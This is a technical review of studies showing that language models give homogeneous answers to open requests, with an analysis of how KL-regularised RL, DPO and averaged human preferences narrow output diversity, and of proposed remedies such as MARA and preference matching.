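One-word answers can be compared without judging whether two texts mean the same thing. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and ran each prompt eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the replies for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58%. When asked to pick any word, the models replied "serendipity" 46% of the time. Two replies drawn at random from the whole pool would therefore match about 90% of the time for trees and a little over 20% of the time for the any-word prompt.

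Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second. Mustard, for example, made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

Without the one-word limit, oak still came first in 95% of the replies about trees, so the limit did not create this agreement. Wording mattered in some categories. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to a request for a gemstone, but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone". Testing a single phrasing can therefore make a category look much more or less varied than it is for users who phrase the request differently.

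A few models consistently gave an unusual answer. For example, Claude Fable 5 answered gouda in all eight runs when asked to name a cheese, while the usual answer was cheddar.

It does little harm if every user who asks a model to name a tree gets the answer "oak". The census does not show how far this pattern extends to stories or advice.

### One river, not two clusters

Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that models concentrate on a few answers, but they object to how Jiang and colleagues described this pattern and to the standard used to judge it. They analysed replies from 15 newer models and replies that Jiang's team shared from 43 of the original models.

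The two groups, rivers and weavers, come from a figure in *Artificial Hivemind* that plots the metaphors for time as points on a plane. An embedding has too many dimensions to plot, so Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions in which the points differ most. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in their own data these two directions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They then ran three clustering algorithms without reducing the data to a plane, and each found more than two groups for every topic. But the number of groups varied widely between algorithms. One found 22 to 41 per topic and another found 4 to 23, so such counts are a poor guide to how many ideas the replies contain.

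Labels are more informative. Of the 2,150 replies from the 43 original models, 90.2% contained a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% anything to do with weaving. These replies had no substantial second group and were more concentrated on the river than those of the newer models, of which 80.5% contained one. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rare comparisons still matter because they show that the models can produce alternatives without being retrained.

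Other topics were less concentrated. Across all twelve metaphor topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of about 48% of the replies that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.3. The model left a fifth of the replies unclassified.

### Is a similarity of 0.8 high?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a null, which is the similarity expected if there were no homogenisation. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those of pairs drawn from the whole pool of replies, and nearly all of these pairs answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 between replies to different requests. Such replies share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two people answering the same request would score much higher just by staying on the subject.

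Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs by clustering embeddings for fifty requests and, separately, by using a language model's labels for fifteen.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
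| Same request, different ideas (by label) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (by cluster) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues, with min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

Replies with different ideas therefore pass the 0.8 threshold fairly often. Jiang and colleagues' pairs pass it about two to three times as often, so the stricter null accounts for only part of their similarity.

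The size of this excess is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but their 79% for ordinary sampling is a share of whole sets of fifty replies, judged by each set's average similarity. If they counted sets in both cases, the ratio compares averages with individual pairs. The null may also be too high, because it was built only from model replies. If models share a writing style, even their different ideas will look alike, and the excess over the null will understate homogenisation. Style seems to matter little when the topics differ, since replies to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 if the same model wrote them and 0.109 if different models did. It could matter more within a topic.

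The null may also be too low, because it shows how similar replies would be if nobody repeated an idea, and people do repeat ideas. If a group of people wrote metaphors for time, more than one would probably compare it to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. That would raise the group's average similarity above the null. Similarity above the null therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people.

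The fifty most similar replies came from eight models. If replies from different models were indistinguishable, fifty would be expected to come from about 22 models, and if every model wrote differently, from only one. Eight is closer to one, but here too, nobody has measured how many writers the fifty most similar replies in a comparable human pool would come from.

Jiang and colleagues did not collect human replies to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to for three prompts but abandoned the pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

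The copy of *Artificial Hivemind* available in October 2026 is worded more cautiously than the text Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the rivers and weavers as "visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection and calls the random pairs "not a matched baseline". It isn't clear whether these changes were a response to the critique.

### Comparisons with people

Other researchers have compared models with people, though on different tasks. Parikh used answers collected around 2004, before chatbots existed. Psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list examples of categories such as trees and fruits, and recorded which example each student gave first. Twenty of the categories matched those in the census. Models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them, and the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of students'.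 Among fruits, 14% of students named orange first, but models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers.

Each student contributed only their first answer, while each model contributed eight answers, so Parikh also compared the two groups using only each model's most frequent answer. Over the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

The tasks differed because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave just one. The shared categories also lean towards those with an obvious favourite. On the other hand, American undergraduates are a fairly uniform group, and a broader group would probably have varied more. People who share a context can also agree more than models do. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada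 and others.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. The law often requires such amounts to be reasonable without specifying them. About half the people received nearly the same instructions as the models and estimated a reasonable amount, while the rest estimated an ideal one. The models' answers often fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and models occasionally treated a matter of judgement as if it had one fixed answer. Because the answers are numbers, a shared writing style cannot explain the lower variation. The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups, which probably made the difference in variation look smaller, since people's answers were more spread out. The models also tended to agree more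 closely with respondents who were white, male, older and more educated, so their answers may leave out some people's views more than others'.

Wenger and Kenett (2026) gave standardised creativity tests to models and people. According to Patel and colleagues' summary, the models' answers were substantially more similar to one another than people's were, even after controlling for differences in structure. This control addresses part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, since a common format can raise similarity even when the ideas differ. However, creativity tests differ from the stories and slogans that users request.

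In studies that recruit people today, some participants may paste in a chatbot's answers, which makes the human group look more like the models and shrinks the gap. This problem ended Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot. Patel and colleagues asked their online participants not to consult outside sources, but some may have done so anyway. Parikh's comparison avoids the problem because students in 2004 had no chatbot to consult.

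Instructions can also make participants more alike than people usually are. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided this by using passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. They asked 18 models to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. People and models may both favour early or long sentences, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, 0.6 more than expected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than expected.

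As a share of the sentences chosen, this excess was 0.040 for readers and 0.203 for the two models. Those two models were unusually close, since the median over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did, at 0.041. Part of the gap between the two models and the readers came from the procedure. The researchers used each model's top choices, but when a reader had marked too many sentences, they took a random selection of them. Treating the models the same way halved the gap to 0.082.

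Some of the gap in agreement between readers and models could also reflect different purposes. Every model had to rank sentences by importance, while readers were free to choose, and some may have wanted a quotation and others a fact to remember. Readers with a shared goal might have agreed more.

Researchers can compare models' output with existing writing without recruiting participants. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared it with the training data available for the same task. They found, for example, that models wrote only positive reviews of books with a mixed reception, which would mislead someone deciding whether to read the book. The same narrowing helped with programming, where the models more often wrote efficient code.

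Experiments on assisted writing come closer to comparing users. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite one by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received ideas from a model wrote stories that seemed individually more creative but were more alike as a group. Unlike repeated sampling of one prompt, this experiment measures what different people produce using the model's output. It doesn't show how similar the model's suggestions were, because the writers added their own material.

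### What survives the dispute

Whichever null is used, 90% of the original models' metaphors for time contained a river, and 95% of the trees in the census were oaks. The human comparisons make it likely that models' answers are also more concentrated than people's on many open requests. This evidence is clearest for one-word choices and weaker for longer writing, where no one has compared models with people answering the same everyday requests. There is also good evidence that different developers' models give similar answers, though how similar depends on the task and the models compared.

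The studies disagree about whether answers are becoming more alike. Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 among newer models, in line with the original study. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that excess agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers, while several recent Claude models moved away. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

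These results don't necessarily conflict. A newer model can include more claims in its essays on the Berlin Wall and still pick the same tree or key sentences as its competitors.

The labels give a rough estimate of how often users who type the same short request into a new conversation will get the same idea. If two people each pick one of Schaeffer and colleagues' fifteen models at random and ask for a metaphor about time, both will get a river about 65% of the time. On an average topic, both will get the most common idea at least 23% of the time, counting only the replies that the labelling model could classify. None of the studies that sampled models directly measured how much earlier conversations and system prompts would change such figures.

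## The view that the training objective narrows answers

The training objective itself could narrow a model's answers, even if training worked perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and much of their argument follows from a short piece of algebra.

### The best distribution under the objective

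For one prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, Q(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J(P) = Σ P(y) R(y) − β Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(P) = −β Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / [ Q(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] )

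The values in square brackets don't usually add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

P*(y) = Q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(P) = β ln Z − β KL(P‖P*)

Z does not depend on P, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at P = P*. P* is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

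Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

P*(a) / P*(b) = ( Q(a) / Q(b) ) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives the river metaphor a probability of 0.5, the thief 0.3 and the weaver 0.2. The reward model scores the river and the thief 1.0 and the weaver 0.9. With β at 0.1, the weaver's probability relative to the other two falls by a factor of exp(−1), or 0.37, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. With β at 0.02, the factor is exp(−5), or 0.007, and the probabilities are about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.002. The weaver then reaches about one user in 600, compared with one in five under the reference model. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 0.38 under the reference model to 0.45 with β at 0.1 and 0.53 with β at 0.02.

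The change comes from a score gap of only 0.1. Under the usual preference formula, that gap means a judge would choose the river over the weaver 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.02, it multiplies the river's advantage by 148. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it multiplies the advantage by more than 10⁴³. However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on P* as halving β. Values of β from runs with different reward models are therefore not comparable.

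### Equal rewards keep a rare answer rare

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the example, the river and the thief remain at five to three. If the weaver also scored 1.0, the best shares would be the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ties are normal in RLVR, where every right answer usually earns 1, so lowering β does not make a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one.

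A rare answer can become as likely as a common one if its reward is higher. The weaver becomes as likely as the river when its reward is higher by β ln(0.5/0.2), which is 0.09 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.02. Training with a weak penalty can therefore favour a rare answer, provided that the reward model scores it higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two good answers, one scoring 0.75 and the other 1.0, where the reference model gave the higher-scoring answer about a seventh of the other's probability. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and in the trained distributions the more likely answer did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

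GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as "multimodal" only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. A distribution can therefore fail their test merely by preserving the reference model's preferences, which leaves rare answers as rare as they were. That is a reasonable complaint about the objective, but it is not homogenisation relative to an earlier stage of training.

Training that rewards all good answers equally can still make users' replies more alike, because it removes bad answers. Suppose the reference model answers "a river" 30% of the time, "a thief" 10% of the time, and otherwise gives one of thousands of incoherent replies. Two users then get the same answer about 10% of the time. If training eliminates the incoherent replies but keeps the three-to-one ratio between the other two, their shares become 75% and 25%, and two users match 62.5% of the time. A study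 that counts incoherent replies as variety would report a large loss of variety, although most users would welcome the change.

### Reverse and forward KL

The objective penalises reverse KL divergence, which Lambert calls mode-seeking. People often blame this choice for homogenisation and expect forward KL, KL(Q‖P), to cover every mode.

The usual illustration of the contrast between reverse and forward KL fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The contrast arises because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability where the target has almost none, so the best curve sits on one peak. Forward KL heavily penalises leaving any part of the target uncovered, so the best curve stretches over both peaks and the valley between them. When GX-Chen and colleagues instead fitted a distribution that could take any shape, minimising either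 KL recovered both peaks. A large language model is much closer to this flexible case, so if P* contains several common answers, minimising the reverse KL to P* should reproduce them all.

Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the best distribution, however. The model's probabilities must sum to one, and at the maximum this requires R(y) + βQ(y)/P(y) to equal the same constant, Λ, for every answer. Rearranging gives

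P(y) = β Q(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three metaphors, the two penalties give these shares:

| β | Penalty | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | Reverse KL | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
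| 0.02 | Forward KL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | Reverse KL | 0.625 | 0.375 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.001 | Forward KL | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.002 |

With a forward-KL penalty, the weaver's share eventually falls more slowly, in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The weaver can still become very rare, and the ratio of the river to the thief remains five to three. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that maximising reward with this penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target, so forward KL's reputation for covering all modes does not carry over to this objective.

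The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the shape of the target distribution to the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. This claim is more careful than the title, and the algebra supports it.

### Rewriting the rewards

The ratio rule also suggests a remedy. If a good answer is rare in the reference model, a developer can add just enough reward to make up the difference. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model gives most often. Every good answer y then receives the reward

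R(z) + β ln( Q(z) / Q(y) )

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. With β at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the river keeps its 1.00, the thief gets 1.05 and the weaver 1.09, and the best shares are one third each. With a threshold of 0.95, the weaver no longer counts as good and its share falls to 0.07.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a task with two right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. They trained it with the standard objective, using several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of these runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, the model gave the two numbers about equally often in many runs and still got the format right.

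The results on open requests were weaker. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts and counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to a separate set of test prompts. The model averaged 4.01 kinds before training. After training with each of two standard algorithms, it averaged 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not clearly reduce the variety that MARA is meant to restore. MARA reached 4.14 with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, and its answers also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But diversity in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 with all four methods.

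One possible reason is that MARA equalises probability across texts rather than across ideas. If a river metaphor has 900 good wordings and a thief metaphor has 100, giving each text the same probability produces the river metaphor 90% of the time. In the researchers' third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA likewise found more high-scoring molecules on average but did not consistently increase the number of broadly different structures.

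### What training adds

Most of the collapsed runs with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on 1, the more likely answer under the starting model, so some must have settled on 2. When two answers have equal rewards, the best distribution under the objective never favours the one that was less likely under the starting model. Something in the training process must have moved the runs that settled on 2 away from that distribution.

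Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a feedback loop. They study a simplified model that has one adjustable number per outcome and maximises expected reward with no penalty. For any two outcomes i and j, the log of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The probability appears in the formula because the model learns from its own samples, and common answers turn up more often.

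Suppose the model gives the river a probability of 0.5, the thief 0.3 and a nonsense reply 0.2, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both metaphors have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each advantage by its probability gives a term of 0.10 for the river and 0.06 for the thief, so the river's probability rises more even though both earned the same reward. Its larger share then gives it the larger update again at the next step.

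Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that collapse is unavoidable even with equal rewards. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the shares don't change. In the example, the drift slows as the nonsense reply disappears. Sinha and colleagues also state that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but their derivation leaves the penalty out. Including it reduces each outcome's reward by β ln(p/Q), so an answer that has grown beyond its reference share gets a lower reward. The shares stop changing at P*, where this reduced reward is the same for every answer.

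So in the simplified model with a penalty, the river's extra gain over the thief is temporary. But the correction is proportional to an answer's current probability, so it is very slow for an answer that has nearly vanished, and a real run may stop long before that answer returns. This could explain the runs that settled on 2. Random variation early in training may have put that number ahead, and a small β would have been too weak to restore the other number.

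Drawing a limited number of samples can also give correct answers unequal rewards when they should be equal. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who draws a batch of answers from the starting model and gives correct ones a reward of 1. Any answer not drawn counts as 0, even if it is correct, so training reduces its probability as if it were wrong. In a batch of sixteen, a correct answer with probability 0.3 almost certainly appears, while one with probability 0.01 appears only 15% of the time. The paper's proof covers a single batch. Later batches would give the rare answer more chances to appear, although its probability may be even lower by then.

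A model's answers can keep narrowing even after it has solved every training problem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a one-layer model trained to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model's routes kept becoming less varied after it reached that stage. The algorithm gave each correct route a reward of 1 and did not subtract the average reward, so the model kept training on whatever routes it had just sampled. Routes that happened to come up more often could then become even more likely.

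These effects matter most when developers omit the penalty, as in Lambert's example of an OLMo-2-7B run. When β is zero and all right answers earn equal reward, every mixture of right answers scores the same, even if it contains only one answer. The objective then doesn't determine how varied the answers will be, so that depends on the starting model and the details of training.

### The penalty as a brake

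Several researchers have reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty protects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective avoids mode collapse, in the sense that P* gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but this definition of avoiding collapse is so weak that a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ is enough for the weaver to meet it.

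Experiments that vary the penalty are more informative. *SuperHF* (2023) compares two runs of a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own outputs. Without a penalty, the model received the highest rewards but produced nearly identical completions. With a penalty weight of 0.35, completions were about as varied as the original LLaMA model's, and the reward was only slightly lower. Wang and colleagues also found that a penalty preserved variety in their route-finding task, though it sometimes lowered accuracy.

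Smaller changes to the weight have had mixed effects. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the weight β from 0.05 to 0.075 in ordinary RLHF on Gemma-2B made the answers more varied and lowered their reward. But *RAFT* (2023), which describes training on a model's highest-scoring samples, reports that diversity hardly changed across weights from 0 to 0.1. This may be because the method was already less prone to drift than standard reinforcement learning.

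#### An early study of RLHF

The best-known early evidence is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at a β of 0.05. They sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts became slightly more alike.

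To test whether the reward model was responsible, Kirk and colleagues took sixteen samples from the SFT model for each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. Selecting answers with the reward model therefore did not reduce variety as training on its scores did, which supports the view that the optimisation matters. However, the comparison covered only variety across posts, where the loss from RLHF was small.

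Kirk and colleagues then raised β, expecting the model to stay closer to the more varied SFT model. Performance fell, as they expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because P* approaches the SFT model as β grows. The trained models were probably not close to P*. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation and call for more research.

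The study also provides little evidence about the requests for which users most want variety, because a summary has to stay faithful to its post, which limits how much it should vary. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on longer replies. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF. This fits the same pattern but does not separate the effect of the objective from that of the reward scores.

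#### Why both sides can be right

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different parts of the objective. Differences in reward concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answers. The penalty counters this by keeping the model close to the reference distribution, which also restrains the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe. But if rivers are already more probable under the reference model, the trained model inherits that imbalance. Calling the whole objective "designed to mode collapse" is fair when the penalty is weak and the scores are unequal. When the good answers score equally and the model reaches P*, their probabilities relative to each other are the same as in the reference model.

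The penalty can also be too weak to restrain the effect of the rewards. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy dropped abruptly late in RLVR with five training recipes, one of which included a KL penalty. They attribute the drops to models concentrating on a single way of solving each problem. They prove that the best distribution puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β. The same reasoning explains the weaver's near-disappearance, and it likewise does not apply when the rewards are tied.

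Two equally good answers to an open request, such as two metaphors, will usually get slightly different reward scores for reasons no reader would care about. When β is low, these differences are enough to determine which one the trained model uses. Scoring errors that vary from text to text may partly cancel out across the many wordings of an idea, but a consistent bias toward one idea will not. Whether a reward model has such a bias depends on the human ratings it was trained on.

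### DPO and the same optimum

DPO has the same best distribution as RLHF, and GX-Chen and colleagues cite the original DPO paper among those that discuss it. Rearranging the ratio rule gives the reward gap between two answers in terms of probabilities alone:

R(a) − R(b) = β ln( P*(a) / P*(b) ) − β ln( Q(a) / Q(b) )

The preference formula converts this gap into the chance that a judge prefers answer a. DPO adjusts the model's probabilities until these chances fit the recorded judgements. If the formula holds and there are enough judgements of every pair of answers, the result is P*.

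Real datasets fall far short of this. Suppose judges compared the river and the weaver a thousand times and chose the river 525 times. The best fit is then a reward gap of 0.1, as in the first example. If they compared the two only once and chose the river, the fit keeps improving as the weaver's probability falls towards zero. This happens for any β above zero, because the KL penalty enters only through the formula and not as a separate term. Since preference datasets often contain a single judgement for each pair of long answers, the outcome depends heavily on when training stops and on how much the model generalises from other pairs.

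DPO also learns only from the answers in its dataset. Its loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, so both can lose probability to a third answer that nobody judged. In RLHF, the model would eventually produce that third answer and the reward model would score it. The algebra is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour after DPO than after RLHF, and the direction of the error is not obvious in advance.

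### Other changes to the objective

The simplest alternative to MARA is to add a bonus for entropy, with weight η, alongside the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best distribution is then proportional to

Q(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp( R(y) / (β+η) )

The first factor flattens the reference model's preferences, and the second weakens the effect of the rewards. With β and η both at 0.1, the shares of the river, thief and weaver are 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, compared with 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08 without the bonus. But the bonus also makes bad answers more likely. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on a number puzzle with many solutions but worsened them on a set of mathematics problems with few.

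Gai and colleagues propose differential smoothing, which gives extra reward for rarity only to correct answers. It subtracts γ ln Q(y) from each correct answer's reward, and if γ equals β, all correct answers end up equally likely, as with MARA. The researchers report gains of up to 6.7% on a mathematics competition, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The second measure is only an indirect sign of variety, since it can rise without users seeing a wider range of good answers.

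Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the answer's share of the current samples. If ten replies include eight rivers, one thief and one weaver, all scoring 1, each river receives 1.25 and the thief and weaver receive 10 each. Each answer's share then settles in proportion to its original reward. On a small grid with several equally good destinations, this method reached all of them, while a standard algorithm ended up at only one.

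Making each answer's share proportional to its reward raises two problems when the answers are metaphors. First, someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer. Second, the shares depend on the absolute size of the rewards. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 67% and 33%, while scores of 12 and 11 give 52% and 48%. The preference formula treats these pairs as equivalent because it uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero from which to measure proportions.

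Other methods reward difference directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes two earlier ones. DARLING multiplies a quality score by a diversity score, and DivPO applies DPO to answers that are unusual and good enough. The paper's own method, MoDA, trains one model to answer under several numbered roles, assigned by instructions such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a diversity reward if it differs in meaning from the nearest answer given under another role and passes a quality threshold set by the starting model's answers to the same prompt.

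When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The trained model's variety came from the role numbers they supplied. Without a role, the model is meant to behave as normal, so a thousand users typing the same request would see little added variety unless the provider assigned them different roles.

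## The view that human ratings narrow answers

The analysis of the KL-regularised objective takes reward scores as given, but in preference training they come from people's comparisons, which may favour one answer over others that are just as good. When raters disagree, a single reward model fitted to all of them gives a consistently higher score to the answer that a modest majority prefers. Raters may also prefer familiar text. Either effect would narrow a model's answers even if training reached the objective's optimal distribution, P*, exactly.

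### How 60% becomes 98%

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons, converts the gap between two answers' scores into each answer's chance of winning the comparison. It gives each answer a strength, exp(r), where r is the answer's score. An answer's chance of winning is its strength divided by the pair's total, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. If 60% of judges prefer the river metaphor to the thief metaphor, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

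Suppose the reference model gives the two metaphors equal probability. The ratio of their optimal probabilities is then exp(ln 1.5 / β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, and users see the metaphors in a 60 to 40 split, matching the judges' preferences. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and the split is roughly 98 to 2.

| Judges who prefer the river | River's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.02 |
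|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Because all users share the model, the thief metaphor nearly disappears for everyone, including the 40% who would have chosen it. When the model splits 60 to 40 between the two metaphors, two users get the same one 52% of the time, and someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of seeing the thief at least once. When the split is about 98 to 2, two users match 97% of the time, and the chance of seeing the thief in three attempts falls to 5%.

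A developer could still defend the 98 to 2 split. If users have the same tastes as the judges and the model can't tell which users prefer which metaphor, that split gives about 60% of users the one they prefer, while the 60 to 40 split does so for only 52%. The drawbacks are that answers vary less and users in the minority get their preferred metaphor less often.

Averaging can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. For example, three equal groups of judges might prefer the thief, the weaver and the arrow respectively, while each group puts the river second and is indifferent between the other two. The river then beats each of the other answers in two-thirds of comparisons, and the others tie with one another. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly by giving the river twice the strength of each other answer. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability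 and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives the river to 99.7% of users.

A 60/40 result is also ambiguous. It could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer the river, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards it. In the first case, different people should get different answers, while in the second, little is lost if everyone gets the same one. Many datasets don't record even the 60/40 split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, notes that when labels are aggregated, a model is rewarded equally for a decisive choice whether the annotators agreed strongly or hardly at all.

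### Preference collapse and a proposed remedy

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a trained model virtually disregards a minority's preference. To show that such minorities are common, they cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects. A small β can cause collapse, but they emphasise the reference model more as a cause.

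Even at β = 1, the trained model reproduces the judges' 60/40 split only if the reference model gives the river and the thief equal probability. If the reference model makes the river nine times as likely as the thief, the trained model's ratio is 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 to 1, which gives the river about 93%. If it favours the thief nine to one, the river gets only about 14%, even though most judges prefer it.

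Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies to the same prompt and compared their probabilities to see how unevenly reference models spread probability. Very often one reply had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about how varied a model's ideas are. One particular short sentence about a river can be a thousand times as probable as one particular long paragraph about a thief, even if the model writes about thieves as often as rivers.

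Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. The model maximises

Σ P(y) ( R(y) − ln P(y) )

which is the usual objective with β at 1 and every answer equally likely under the reference model. The best distribution is therefore proportional to exp(R(y)), and the river and thief come out at 60 to 40 whatever their probabilities were before. Unfortunately, exp(R) is above zero for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense, and models trained this way sometimes failed to write natural sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the matching only to replies with a high enough probability under the reference model and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

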